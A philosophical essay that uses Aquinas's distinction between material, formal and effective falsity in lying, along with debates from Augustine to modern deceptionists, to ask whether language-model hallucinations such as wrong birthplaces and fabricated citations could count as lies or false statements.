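# Aquinas's Three Falsities of a Lie and the Errors of AI Language Models

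## Aquinas's question about lying and what an AI hallucination is

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next word, and it produces whole sentences by repeating that prediction. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may continue with "Chicago" instead of the correct answer, Honolulu. The example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study of what happens inside models when they produce falsehoods. Researchers call an output like this a hallucination. If a person had said the same thing, a listener who knew better could ask whether the speaker was lying or mistaken, but it is less clear that either word fits a model.

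In his *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar who taught theology at Paris, distinguishes the falsity of what someone says from the will to say something false and from the intention to deceive. He holds that the will to say something false is what makes a lie. A language model's error may seem to consist only of false words. Testing that idea requires some of Aquinas's vocabulary and some facts about how models work.

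### The *Summa* and question 110

Aquinas wrote the *Summa* for beginners in theology, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* (2022) notes, nobody today thinks of it as a beginner's book. The first part covers God and creation, the first half of the second part covers human action in general, and the second half covers the virtues in detail. He never finished the third part, on Christ and the sacraments. Ross (2001), in *The Summa Theologica of St Thomas Aquinas*, counts 512 questions and 2,669 articles. A "question" is a topic, and an "article" is a single yes-or-no problem within it. The citation "II-II, q. 110, a. 1" means the second half of the second part, question 110, article 1.

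Every article has the same layout. Aquinas poses the problem and lists objections, which are arguments for the answer he will reject. He then presents a short counter-argument, the *sed contra* ("but on the other hand"), usually a line from Scripture or an older authority. Finally, he gives his own answer and replies to each objection. *The structure of a medieval quaestio*, a one-page guide for students, warns that Aquinas speaks in his own voice only in the answer and the replies.

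The first article of his question on *Lying* shows why. Aquinas asks whether lying is always opposed to truthfulness. One objection is that a person who utters a truth while believing it false is lying, so lying and truth can occur together and cannot be opposites. Another is that truthfulness concerns deeds as well as words, whereas lying concerns words alone. A third is that the liar's sin is the desire to deceive, which offends against benevolence or justice rather than truthfulness. In the *sed contra*, Aquinas quotes Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who was his main authority on the subject, defining a lie as a false statement uttered with intent to deceive. Aquinas's own definition, in the answer that follows, leaves out the intent to deceive. He replies to the second objection that "word" here covers every sign, so a person who nods to signify something false is also lying.

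Aquinas discusses truthfulness in question 109 and the vices opposed to it in the next four: lying in 110, dissimulation and hypocrisy in 111, boasting in 112 and false self-deprecation in 113. He connects the whole group to justice, because people owe one another an honest account of things. No court enforces this moral debt, but he thinks people depend on it, because they could not live together unless they believed one another.

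### Truth in the intellect and truthfulness in the will

Aquinas uses one Latin word, *veritas*, for both the truth of a belief and the truthfulness of a person, so he has to distinguish them by argument. In question 16 of the first part, headed *Truth*, he places truth primarily in the intellect. A thought is true when it matches the thing it is about. The intellect knows this match only when it judges, that is, when it affirms or denies something about a thing. The eye, by contrast, can hold an accurate likeness of a thing without knowing that the likeness is accurate. Spoken sentences are true in a derived way, as signs of a true understanding.

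In the same question, Aquinas describes the virtue of truthfulness as the truth by which a person, in words and deeds, "manifests himself as he is". This includes honest remarks about things other than oneself, such as the weather, because what people believe is part of how they are. The virtue involves the will because a person who knows something must still choose to make it known through words or gestures.

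Suppose a traveller misreads a timetable and tells a stranger that the train leaves at 9:10, when it leaves at 9:40. The traveller's belief is false, but the traveller has been truthful. Another traveller, who reads the timetable correctly and says 9:10 out of mischief, knows the truth but is not being truthful.

### Matter and form, object and end

Aquinas took from Aristotle the idea that physical things consist of matter and form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tree whose branches bend under an early snowfall. The tree underlies the change and takes on a new form, its bent shape. If the storm kills the tree, it loses the more basic form that made it a tree. Form matters to the theory of lying because it determines what kind of thing something is. Matter and form are also relative. A brick's shape is form with respect to the clay, and the finished brick is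 matter with respect to the wall.

Aquinas applies this scheme to human acts. According to *Treatise on Action*, a set of teaching notes on that part of the *Summa*, he treats an act by analogy with a substance, as having a nature that depends on its object. The object is what the act deals with, which in theft is somebody else's property. The end is what the agent wants, such as money to pay a debt.

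Aquinas explains how the two fit together in question 18 of the first half of the second part, *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*. He argues that a voluntary act has an inner side, the willing, and an outer side, the thing done. The outward act gets its kind from its object, and the act of willing gets its kind from the end. Because the will uses the limbs as instruments, what belongs to the will is related to the outward act as form is to matter. He quotes Aristotle's remark that someone who steals in order to commit adultery is more an adulterer than a thief. Similarly, a man might give money to a beggar so that the neighbours will admire him. He hands over the money just as he would if he acted from pity, but his end is vainglory, and this shapes what he is doing.

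However, an act's end does not cancel the moral character of its object. Aquinas says that a man who steals in order to commit adultery commits two evils in one act. He also holds that not everything a person does is a moral act. Scratching one's beard without thinking is neither morally good nor bad, because it does not come from deliberate reason. A language model's false output could therefore be a lie, a mistake, or not a moral act at all.

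The remaining pair of terms is *per se* and *per accidens*. What the agent intends belongs to an act per se, and what falls outside that intention belongs to it per accidens. If someone opens a window to air a room and the cat gets out, airing the room is per se and letting the cat out is per accidens. Aquinas applies this distinction in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, article 7 of question 64. A single act of self-defence may save the defender's life and kill the attacker. He argues that moral acts take their kind from what the agent intends, so if the defender intends only to stay alive, the killing is outside the intention. Force out of proportion to the danger still makes the defence unlawful, however, and in the next article he holds that someone who kills by chance may still be guilty for lack of due care.

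### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. A simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. If the procedure always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same output, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, outputs vary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times in May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

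The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody enters facts one by one, and the model holds a fact in the way those numbers make some continuations more probable than others. A model processes text in a stack of layers. Cheang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe three steps by which a model typically completes a prompt about Obama's birthplace correctly. The early layers build a numerical representation of "Barack Obama" that encodes attributes of the man. Middle layers carry this information to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Upper layers then extract the birthplace, and the model outputs "Honolulu".

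Kalai and colleagues think that a language model's errors come from fitting it to its training text. They prove that a well-fitted model should be expected to generate certain errors even if that text contains none. A program that always output "I don't know" would avoid error, but it would be useless as a model of language. They don't think the cause is that a model produces one word at a time and can reach a point where no good ending is available, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time.

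Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. In one common method, people rate alternative responses, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This preference is one of several reasons why post-training can encourage guessing.

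### What "hallucination" covers

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a language model generates. Because the definition requires plausibility, misspelling a greeting as "Greatings" is an error but doesn't count as a hallucination. The word is disputed because in people it names a disorder of perception. Kalai and colleagues keep it but grant that the model's error is fundamentally different.

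Researchers measure hallucination against the world, as with a wrong birthday, or against a supplied source, as when a summary gives a figure that isn't in the document. The usual technical terms roughly match this division. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind with the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, and answers from two other companies' models went as high as 7.

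An output can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose sales rose 5 per cent, but a memo misprints the figure as 3 per cent. If a model's summary of the memo gives the figure as 5 per cent, the summary is true but unfaithful to the memo. Some researchers therefore define hallucination as output that is not grounded in the prompt or the training data, whether or not it is true. In what follows, "hallucination" means fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source.

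### Four cases

In Case A, a model gives the wrong birthplace for a famous person, "Chicago" for Obama. The error can be traced to the text that models learn from, where the two names often occur together because Obama made his career in Chicago. The association is strong enough to make the model name the wrong city when it states where he was born.

In Case B the person is obscure. Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Portland" although it has learned nothing about anyone of that name. To distinguish such answers from Case A, the researchers put 12,293 factual prompts to the model LLaMA-3-8B, cut the internal path from the person or thing named to the point where the answer appears, and recorded how far the model's probabilities shifted. A large shift meant that the answer had depended on the name. Of the wrong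 answers, 1,406 depended on the name, as in Case A, and 7,381 did not, as in Case B. Among the least-known subjects, 94 per cent of all answers were Case B and 1 per cent were Case A. Among the best-known, the shares were 34 and 14 per cent.

Case C is a fabricated citation, scholarly or legal. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave different titles and the wrong universities. None gave the right title or year. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief containing AI-fabricated legal authorities, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute,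 according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after finding "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings. As in these court cases, Case C often involves both a program that generated the citation and a person who presented it as genuine.

Case D is a guess that happens to be true. A user asks for the birthday of someone the model has learned nothing about, and the model outputs the correct date. This will be rare for birthdays, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, but a guess between two options would be right about half the time. The model produces the correct date in the same way as the false output in Case B.

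## How Aquinas separates the three falsities and why only one makes a lie

In Case D, a language model outputs the right date by the same process that usually produces a wrong one. People can also say something true by accident. A man who wants to mislead a stranger may name a street he believes is wrong and unknowingly send her the right way. Aquinas holds that this man has lied. He explains why in the answer of article 1, where he separates three falsities that people usually treat as one.

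### From a moral act to three falsities

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas begins with his principle that a moral act takes its kind, or species, from its object and its end. For him, the act in which a person is truthful or lies is a statement (*enuntiatio*), in which reason joins a sign to what it signifies in order to make something known. Animals also make things known, he says, but they do so by instinct, without intending to. A statement is a moral act only if it depends on what the will intends.

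The object of a statement is the true or the false, much as the object of sight is colour. A disordered will can therefore aim to say something false, and it can also aim at the characteristic effect of a false statement, which is that somebody believes it. When the words are false and both aims are present, Aquinas counts three falsities in one act: material, formal and effective (*materialiter*, *formaliter* and *effective*). Two English translations are in common use, the older one by the English Dominicans, as in CCEL's *Whether lying is always opposed to truth?*, and Alfred Freddoso's, *Lying*.

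| Falsity | Aquinas's Latin | Dominican translation | Freddoso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | *falsum sit id quod enuntiatur* | "falsehood of what is said" | "what is stated is false" |
| Formal | *voluntas falsum enuntiandi* | "the will to tell a falsehood" | "an intention (voluntas) to state what is false" |
| Effective | *intentio fallendi* | "the intention to deceive" | "an intention (intentio) to deceive" |

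Aquinas moves freely between the words *voluntas* and *intentio*, as Brower (2023) notes in *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*. He describes the third falsity as a *voluntas* to plant something false, and a few lines earlier he writes that the *intentio* of a disordered will can bear on either aim. Freddoso translates both words as "intention" and prints the Latin beside it. The older Dominican translation uses "will" for the first and "intention" for the second, which might suggest that willing a falsehood and intending a deception are different kinds of mental act. Formal and effective falsity differ in what the speaker aims at, which is a false statement in formal falsity and a false belief in somebody else's mind in effective falsity.

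Aquinas ascribes effective falsity to an act because of what the speaker wants to bring about, although Freddoso's "falsity in the effect" suggests that someone has actually come to believe something false. If a salesman swears that a car has had one owner in order to deceive a customer, his statement has effective falsity even if the customer doesn't believe him. The honest traveller who misread the timetable leaves a stranger with a false belief, but his statement has no effective falsity because he didn't mean to deceive.

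For Aquinas, the matter of a lie is the false words, the form is the choice to say something false, and deception is an effect of the completed act. The intention to deceive might seem to be the form instead, because he argued earlier in the *Summa* that the end is related to the outward act as form is to matter, and deceiving someone looks like the end for which people say false things. His answer depends on treating saying something false as already an aim of the will. A speaker who knows the truth and says the opposite has chosen a false statement, whatever he hopes to gain by it.

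Austriaco (2025), in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*, analyzes a lie using Aristotle's four causes. The liar is the efficient cause, the falsehood the material cause, the will to speak it the formal cause, and the deception of the listener the final cause, or purpose. Brower thinks that "effective" alludes to the efficient cause, not the final cause. Austriaco describes the material falsehood as a mismatch between words and mind. Aquinas can't mean this, because an honest mistake is materially false even though the speaker's words match their mind.

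### Why the will to say something false makes the lie

Aquinas defines a lie by formal falsity alone. In support, he says that *mendacium*, the Latin word for a lie, comes from speaking *contra mentem*, against the mind, though the arguments that follow are stronger than this etymology.

If someone says something false while believing it true, the statement is materially false, but the speaker doesn't intend the falsity, so it belongs to the act only incidentally (per accidens). Aquinas adds that nothing incidental can be a specific difference, the feature that distinguishes one kind of thing within a genus, as reason distinguishes human beings from other animals. An honest statement that happens to be wrong is therefore not a lie. The Dominican translators call such a statement "not a perfect lie", which sounds like a lie of a lower grade. Freddoso's wording, that it lacks the complete nature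 of lying, is less misleading, because the statement lacks the one falsity that makes a lie.

In the opposite case, a speaker says something true while thinking it false. The act then has falsity per se and truth per accidens, and Aquinas concludes that it is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner of the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, thinks his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding with his cousins but tells his guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact there, and the guards arrest him.

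Brower objects that if Ibbieta had only tried to lie and failed, lying would be partly a matter of luck. Two prisoners could make the same choice in the same state of mind, and only one would have lied, depending on where a third man was hiding. The argument isn't conclusive by itself, because many voluntary acts depend partly on things outside a person's control. A man who shoots at another and misses, for example, hasn't killed him. But Aquinas has already defined lying as a vice opposed to truthfulness, which is a virtue of the will, and being wrong about where Gris was hiding doesn't make Ibbieta's will any more truthful.

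The Dominican translation contains an error here. Aquinas describes a speaker *habens voluntatem falsum dicendi*, "having the will to say something false", but the translators write "through having the will to deceive". This makes him seem to hold that anyone who tells a truth in order to deceive has lied. Janet Smith, who teaches ethics at a Catholic seminary, draws this conclusion from the sentence in *Why Tollefsen and Pruss are Wrong about Lying*, published in First Things. *On the Ethics of Lying* (Coyle, 2025) also includes the aim of deceiving when it restates the sentence. The Latin doesn't support either reading, because Aquinas is writing about someone who says what he thinks is false and happens to be right, not someone who says what he knows is true in the hope of misleading.

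Aquinas grants that the intention to deceive belongs to lying in some way, as a completion (*perfectio*) of the lie, but denies that it belongs to the species, which is what makes a statement a lie. He compares a lie told without this intention to a heavy body held up by force. In the physics he took from Aristotle, a stone has a form that inclines it downwards. A stone that is held up is still a stone, because a thing belongs to its kind by having the form, even when the form's usual effect is missing. Similarly, a willed false statement tends to deceive, since people generally believe what others tell them, and it remains a lie even when the speaker doesn't intend to deceive.

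The comparison doesn't quite fit. Falling is an effect, so a stone that doesn't fall resembles a lie that deceives nobody, whereas Aquinas needs a parallel for a lie whose teller doesn't want to deceive. On Brower's reading, a willed falsehood is disposed to come with an intention to deceive, as a stone is disposed to fall, but neither has to. Aquinas supplies a better link in article 3, where he distinguishes the act in itself from the act as the agent means it. A joking lie, he says, is deceptive by the kind of deed it is, although the speaker doesn't intend to deceive and his manner of telling it deceives nobody. The tendency to deceive thus belongs to the statement, as weight belongs to the stone, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive.

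Aquinas uses these results to answer the objections. To the objection that lying and truth can occur together, he replies that we judge a thing by what it is formally and per se rather than materially and per accidens. Saying something true while intending to say something false is therefore more opposed to truthfulness than saying something false while intending to say the truth. Ibbieta, whose sentence is true, is further from truthfulness than the traveller with the timetable. Aquinas answers the objection about deeds by counting nods and other signs as words. The third objection rests on the desire to deceive, which he says belongs to the completion of a lie and not to its species, just as no effect belongs to the species of its cause. Freddoso's translation, "some effects do not belong", is weaker than the Latin, which excludes every effect.

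The definition depends on Aquinas's view, in article 3, that words are by nature signs of what a person thinks, so using them to signify what one doesn't have in mind is disordered in itself. He therefore considers lying a sin even apart from the harm it does to others. He concludes that nobody may lie, even to rescue someone from danger, though one may prudently hide the truth. He also concludes that a man who sincerely makes a promise and later breaks it hasn't lied, because his words matched what he had in mind when he spoke.

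### The eight combinations

Each of the three falsities can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A speaker has effective falsity if he intends to make someone believe something that he himself thinks is false.

| Material | Formal | Effective | Example | A lie for Aquinas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A traveller knows that the train leaves at 9:40 and tells a stranger 9:10, out of mischief. | Yes, with its completion |
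| Yes | Yes | No | A guilty defendant says "I am innocent" to a court that he thinks knows the facts, expecting nobody to believe him. | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ibbieta sends the guards to the cemetery, where Gris is hiding after all. | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | A defendant wrongly thinks that he fired the fatal shot. He says "I did not kill him" to a court that he thinks is certain of his guilt, expecting nobody to believe him. | Yes |
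| Yes | No | Yes | A man wrongly thinks that there are robbers on the north road. He says so to a woman who distrusts him, so that she will disbelieve him and go that way. | No |
| No | No | Yes | The same man says the same thing for the same reason, and the robbers are there. | No |
| Yes | No | No | A traveller misreads the timetable and tells a stranger 9:10 in good faith. | No |
| No | No | No | A traveller reads the timetable correctly and tells a stranger 9:40. | No |

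A model's hallucination fits most naturally in the row with material falsity alone. The traveller in that row believes what he says, but a case belongs there whenever the words are false and both aims are absent.

Brower puts Aquinas's definition in the form that modern philosophers use. He first defines assertion: a speaker S asserts a proposition p if and only if S performs some observable action with the intention of expressing p. The definition of lying follows:

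S lies if and only if (i) S asserts p, and (ii) S believes that p is false.

This version replaces Aquinas's will to say something false with a belief about what one intentionally asserts. Usually the two are equivalent. A frightened witness who swears to a story he knows is untrue may wish it were true, but in choosing to assert it he chooses to assert something false. Brower then summarises how each falsity relates to lying.

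| Falsity | Necessary for a lie? | Sufficient for a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Material | No | No |
| Effective | No | Yes |
| Formal | Yes | Yes |

His "yes" for effective falsity conflicts with the two examples of the man and the north road. Brower argues that anyone who makes a statement to deceive must express, directly or by implication, the false proposition he wants the hearer to believe. Someone who answers an invitation to the cinema with "I've got to work" directly asserts that he has to work and indirectly asserts that he can't come. If indirect assertions count as assertions, a speaker who implies what he thinks is false has lied.

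This argument may well cover many misleading truths, but it doesn't cover the case of the man on the north road. He tells the woman that there are robbers on the road and relies on her to disbelieve him. He doesn't imply that the road is safe, because if she took him to be telling her that, she would distrust it too and stay away. He intends to deceive her without asserting, even indirectly, anything he thinks is false, so by Brower's own formula he hasn't lied. Effective falsity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lie.

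### Augustine's two speakers

The example of the robbers comes from Augustine's *De mendacio*. The editor's note to the English translation, *On Lying*, dates the book to about 395, before Augustine became a bishop. Augustine later found it obscure and troublesome and ordered it removed from his works. When he discovered that it still existed, he kept it because it contained some necessary things that his second book on lying, *Contra mendacium*, did not.

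In The Logic Museum's edition of *De Mendacio*, Augustine says that a liar has a double heart (*duplex cor*). The liar keeps back what he knows or thinks to be true and puts forward something he knows or thinks to be false. Augustine infers that we should judge whether someone lies by what is in his mind, not by whether what he says is true. Aquinas agrees with him up to this point. Augustine adds that a person who says something false in good faith may be rash but doesn't lie. In the same paragraph, however, he says the liar's fault is the desire to deceive, so he has to ask how to judge a speaker who has a double heart but no desire to deceive.

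To test this, he imagines two men who know that robbers are lying in wait on a road, each talking to a traveller who distrusts him. One man wants to protect the traveller, so he falsely says that there are no robbers, expecting the traveller to disbelieve him and keep off the road. The other wants to betray the traveller, so he truthfully says that there are robbers, expecting the traveller to disbelieve him and take the road. Only the second man intends to deceive, although what he says is true.

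It is easy to see which of them sinned, but Augustine wants to know which of them lied. To separate the two questions, he points out that the motives could be reversed. Some people have destroyed themselves on learning a truth, and others would have done so if they hadn't believed the bad news was false. He then tries four definitions of lying.

| A lie is an utterance made with ... | The protector | The betrayer |
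|---|---|---|
| the will to utter something false | lied | did not lie |
| the will to deceive | did not lie | lied |
| the will to any falsity | lied | lied |
| the will to utter something false in order to deceive | did not lie | did not lie |

Under the first definition, the protector lied because he chose to say something false, while the betrayer did not because he chose to say something true. Under the second, only the betrayer lied, because only he wanted the traveller to believe something false. Under the third, both men lied, because the protector willed that his words be false and the betrayer willed that the traveller think his true words false. Under the fourth, neither man lied, because it requires a willed falsehood that serves a deception, and neither man both willed to say something false and meant to deceive.

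Augustine doesn't choose among the four definitions. He writes that nobody doubts that a person who willingly utters a falsehood in order to deceive is lying, and that whether only this counts as a lie is another question. Aquinas quotes only the first half of this remark in his *sed contra*, citing it as *Contra mendacium*. In Augustine's text, that half describes the one case on which all four definitions agree, but quoted by itself it looks like a definition.

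Aquinas in effect chooses the first definition. His phrase for formal falsity, *voluntas falsum enuntiandi* (the will to utter something false), is the same one Augustine uses. He is therefore committed to saying that the protector lied and the betrayer did not. It is hard to accept that the protector lied, because he may have saved a life and misled nobody. The betrayer still did a grave wrong by sending a traveller to be robbed, whether or not he lied.

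Augustine's view on whether lying requires an intention to deceive is less clear than later writers suggest. Austriaco quotes other passages in which Augustine includes the will to deceive in his account of lying. D. Hughes, in the encyclopedia article *Lying*, reports that some followers of Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian of the generation after Aquinas, cited Augustine to argue that this intention is essential. Almost all other theologians sided with Aquinas. Hughes takes the disputed phrase in *De mendacio* to be a remark about harmful lies rather than a general definition. In that passage, at least, Augustine leaves the matter open.

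Augustine is more lenient than Aquinas about jokes. He sets them aside at the start of his discussion because a joker's tone and mood make it plain that he does not mean to deceive. T. Slater's "Lying" in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* (1910) combines the two authorities. Slater defines a lie as a statement at variance with the mind, and accepts that a notorious liar can lie without hoping to deceive anyone. But he holds that a statement made merely and obviously as a joke is not a lie, because a lie must be naturally capable of deceiving.

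### Whether a lie needs an intention to deceive

Philosophers still disagree about Augustine's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two sides deceptionists and non-deceptionists. The definition it describes as traditional is deceptionist. On this definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. Augustine's protector therefore hasn't lied under this definition.

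Some deceptionists don't require a liar to intend that the hearer believe what he says. Donald Davidson, in a passage that Brower quotes, observes that a liar who thinks his hearer perverse may say the opposite of what he wants the hearer to believe. In Davidson's view, the deceit concerns the liar's sincerity. The liar must intend to represent himself as believing what he does not, and to keep that intention hidden. Suppose a crime boss suspects that one of his men is a police informant, and tells the man that there are no informants in the organisation. He doesn't expect the man to believe this, but he wants the man to think that he believes it himself. The boss has lied by Davidson's test but not by the traditional definition.

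Brower's counterexample removes this kind of deceit as well. A guilty defendant believes that the judge and jurors all know he is guilty, but will convict him if and only if he confesses. He says "I am innocent." He can't intend anyone to believe him, or to think him sincere, because he is convinced that neither is possible. He can still intend to express his innocence, to stay out of prison or to show contempt for his accusers, and Brower thinks he has plainly lied.

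It is implausible for a deceptionist to deny that the defendant can intentionally express his innocence. A child whose parents know that she stole some gum can still shake her head when they ask her. Few parents would accept that the child has asserted something false but hasn't lied, so this reply isn't promising either. A more serious reply is that neither the defendant nor the child has asserted anything. On a popular view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, asserting something means trying to get hearers to believe it, or at least to give them evidence for it, and the defendant does neither.

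Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan reach a similar result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the hearer is justified in taking him to believe it. They apply this to Kant's example of a thief who seizes a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. If the man says "I have no money", they conclude, he isn't asserting it and so isn't lying.

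This reply implies that a sworn witness who fears a violent defendant, and gives a false story without intending anyone to believe it, has asserted nothing on the Gricean view. Yet testimony under oath seems as clear a case of assertion as there could be. Lackey, a deceptionist, argues that such a witness does intend to be deceptive, because he intends to conceal information. That argument fits a witness who withholds what he saw better than it fits Brower's defendant, whose guilt everyone in the room already knows.

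Other deceptionists argue that a bald-faced lie is meant to deceive someone other than the hearer, such as the court as an institution. A bald-faced lie is one that the speaker believes the hearer knows to be a lie. *Bald-faced lying to institutions* replies to an argument of this kind by Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska that their premises show only that some people who tell such lies intend to deceive, not that all do. Krstic (2021) offers a further counterexample, in which Pinocchio intends the police to believe neither what he asserts nor that he believes it himself. Surveys of ordinary opinion don't settle the dispute. According to *Bald-Faced Lies*, a handbook chapter that summarises the experiments, people often judge these utterances to be both lies and deceptive.

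Sorensen and Proops (2024), in *How to lie to God*, argue that for most of his career Kant thought a lie requires an intention to deceive, and that he eventually followed Aquinas in rejecting this requirement. They consider the change an improvement because it allows for lies to an omniscient being. For example, someone who recites a prayer he doesn't believe, to a God he thinks can read his heart, speaks against his mind with no hope of deceiving. They add that Kant believed he had done something like this in his youth, largely because of his religious training.

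Aquinas's side has the stronger case on whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Its defenders can take the courtroom examples at face value, whereas deceptionists have to redescribe each one. But its defenders need an account of assertion to explain why actors, novelists and ironists aren't lying when they say things they believe are false. A deceptionist can point out that these speakers don't normally intend to deceive anyone. Brower's account is too weak to exclude them, since an actor who says "I am the king" arguably performs an observable action with the intention of expressing that proposition. Some non-deceptionists add that a liar must warrant the truth of what he states, which an actor does not do.

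Austriaco, a Dominican like Aquinas, raises the same difficulty about everyday speech. When he first came to the United States as a student, he answered "How are you doing?" by saying he was unwell and got a perplexed look. He argues that a sick person who replies "Pretty good" to a colleague in a corridor has not lied, because the exchange is a greeting, whereas a patient who misreports his health to a doctor has. He holds that lies are disordered assertions. Aquinas could accept that much, since he too defines a lie as a kind of statement. Austriaco also exempts false claims made to enemy spies and Nazi officers. It is harder to see how Aquinas could agree with this, because a person who tells an officer that nobody is hiding in the house seems to be making a statement and willing its falsity.

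## Material falsity: whether a false output is a false statement

Of the eight combinations in the table, material falsity alone best fits a hallucination, as it does the honest traveller's wrong answer. But all eight describe statements, and Aquinas finds material falsity in "what is stated". If a language model can't make statements, its wrong answers don't belong in the table at all.

### A statement as an act of reason

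In article 1 of *Lying*, Aquinas calls a statement an act of reason because every representation involves bringing things together (*collatio*), which is the work of reason. A person who says "The train leaves at 9:40" takes the words to stand for a departure and says them to let somebody know about it.

Austriaco describes studies in which vervet monkeys gave distinct alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that heard recordings reacted differently to each. On Aquinas's view, a leopard call makes the leopard's presence known, but only by instinct, so it isn't a statement. Brower notes that Aquinas has no special name for this kind of expression.

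These remarks suggest an argument against applying material falsity to models:

1. Only a statement can be materially false in Aquinas's sense.
2. A statement is an act of reason.
3. A language model has no reason.
4. Therefore a language model's output is not a statement and can't be materially false.

The conclusion is odd because it implies that "Obama was born in Chicago" would be false if a person said it but not if a model generated it. But the argument is valid and its second premise is Aquinas's own, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first or third premise.

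Rituparna Roy and Paula Oliveira e Silva defend something close to the third premise in *Words Without Knowledge* (Blog of the APA, 2026). They draw on Augustine's dialogue *On the Teacher*, in which signs only direct the mind to something else, and nobody can recognise a sign as a sign without already knowing what it means. On their view, a model uses signs very efficiently but has no inner grasp of what they signify. A reader commented that some philosophers think understanding a language just is mastering its rules. Such a philosopher can accept that people need experience to master the rules and still hold that models have mastered them from text alone. The third premise is therefore disputed, but granting it gives the argument its best chance. The remaining question is whether a sentence can be false if no reason produced it.

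In the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that angels who take on bodies form sounds in the air like human voices, but do not properly speak through those bodies (*Whether the angels exercise functions of life in the bodies assumed?*, aquinas.cc).

Aquinas's reason is that speech is an activity of living things and the body an angel assumes isn't alive, not that the angel lacks a mind. In one of the article's examples, from the Book of Tobit, Tobias asks an angel whether he knows the way to the city of the Medes, and the angel says he does and has often walked it. The angel understands the question and means his answer. Since Aquinas counts even a nod as a "word" when someone uses it to signify, the angel presumably makes a statement without strictly speaking. The example is therefore a poor precedent for chatbots, because it doesn't show that words which merely resemble speech can't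 be true or false.

### Truth and falsity in words and made things

Aquinas's account of spoken truth helps the objector more. In article 7 of *Truth*, he says that a sentence is true only as a sign, just as people call urine healthy because it is a sign of an animal's health, although there is no health in the urine itself. An objector could add that a liquid mixed in a laboratory to look like healthy urine isn't a sign of any animal's health, and that a sentence with no understanding behind it might similarly be a sign of neither truth nor error.

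However, Aquinas can't mean that a sentence takes its truth from the speaker's own opinion. Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta didn't believe what he said, yet his words signified a true opinion. Likewise, "Obama was born in Chicago" signifies an opinion that would be false in anyone who held it. The objector can reply that Ibbieta at least understood his sentence. He did, so his case shows only that a sentence can be true when the speaker doesn't believe it, and leaves open whether it can be true when nobody understands it.

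Aquinas comes closer to this question in article 8, where he says that a spoken proposition has two kinds of truth. While Socrates is sitting, "Socrates is sitting" has the truth of a thing, because it is a meaningful expression, and the truth of signification, because it signifies a true opinion. When Socrates gets up, the sentence keeps the truth of a thing but loses the truth of signification. If someone had written it on a wall, it would become false when he got up, even if nobody was thinking about it.

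The first kind of truth belongs to made things generally. A house is a true house when it has the form its builder had in mind. In New Advent's *Question 17. Falsity*, Aquinas says that an artefact is false in itself when it falls short of the form of the art, as a botched piece of work does. A thing can also be false in relation to the people who encounter it, because its appearance naturally leads them to a false opinion. Tin is false gold, and gall is false honey. The likeness must tend to mislead in most cases. Aquinas adds that things don't deceive by their own nature, but only give occasion for error.

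A language model is an artefact, so it can be false in these ways whether or not it has reason. Whether a wrong answer makes the model badly made depends on what its makers were trying to build. Pretraining fits a model to predict text, and a base model that completes a sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" may be predicting text well. Developers who then train the model to answer correctly have a different aim, and the same output falls short of it. Hallucinations also resemble tin that passes for gold, since they are plausible enough to be mistaken for correct answers. But neither kind of falsity is the material falsity of question 110, because tin and a badly built house can be false in these ways even though nobody has said anything.

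### A parrot, a misprint and a stopped clock

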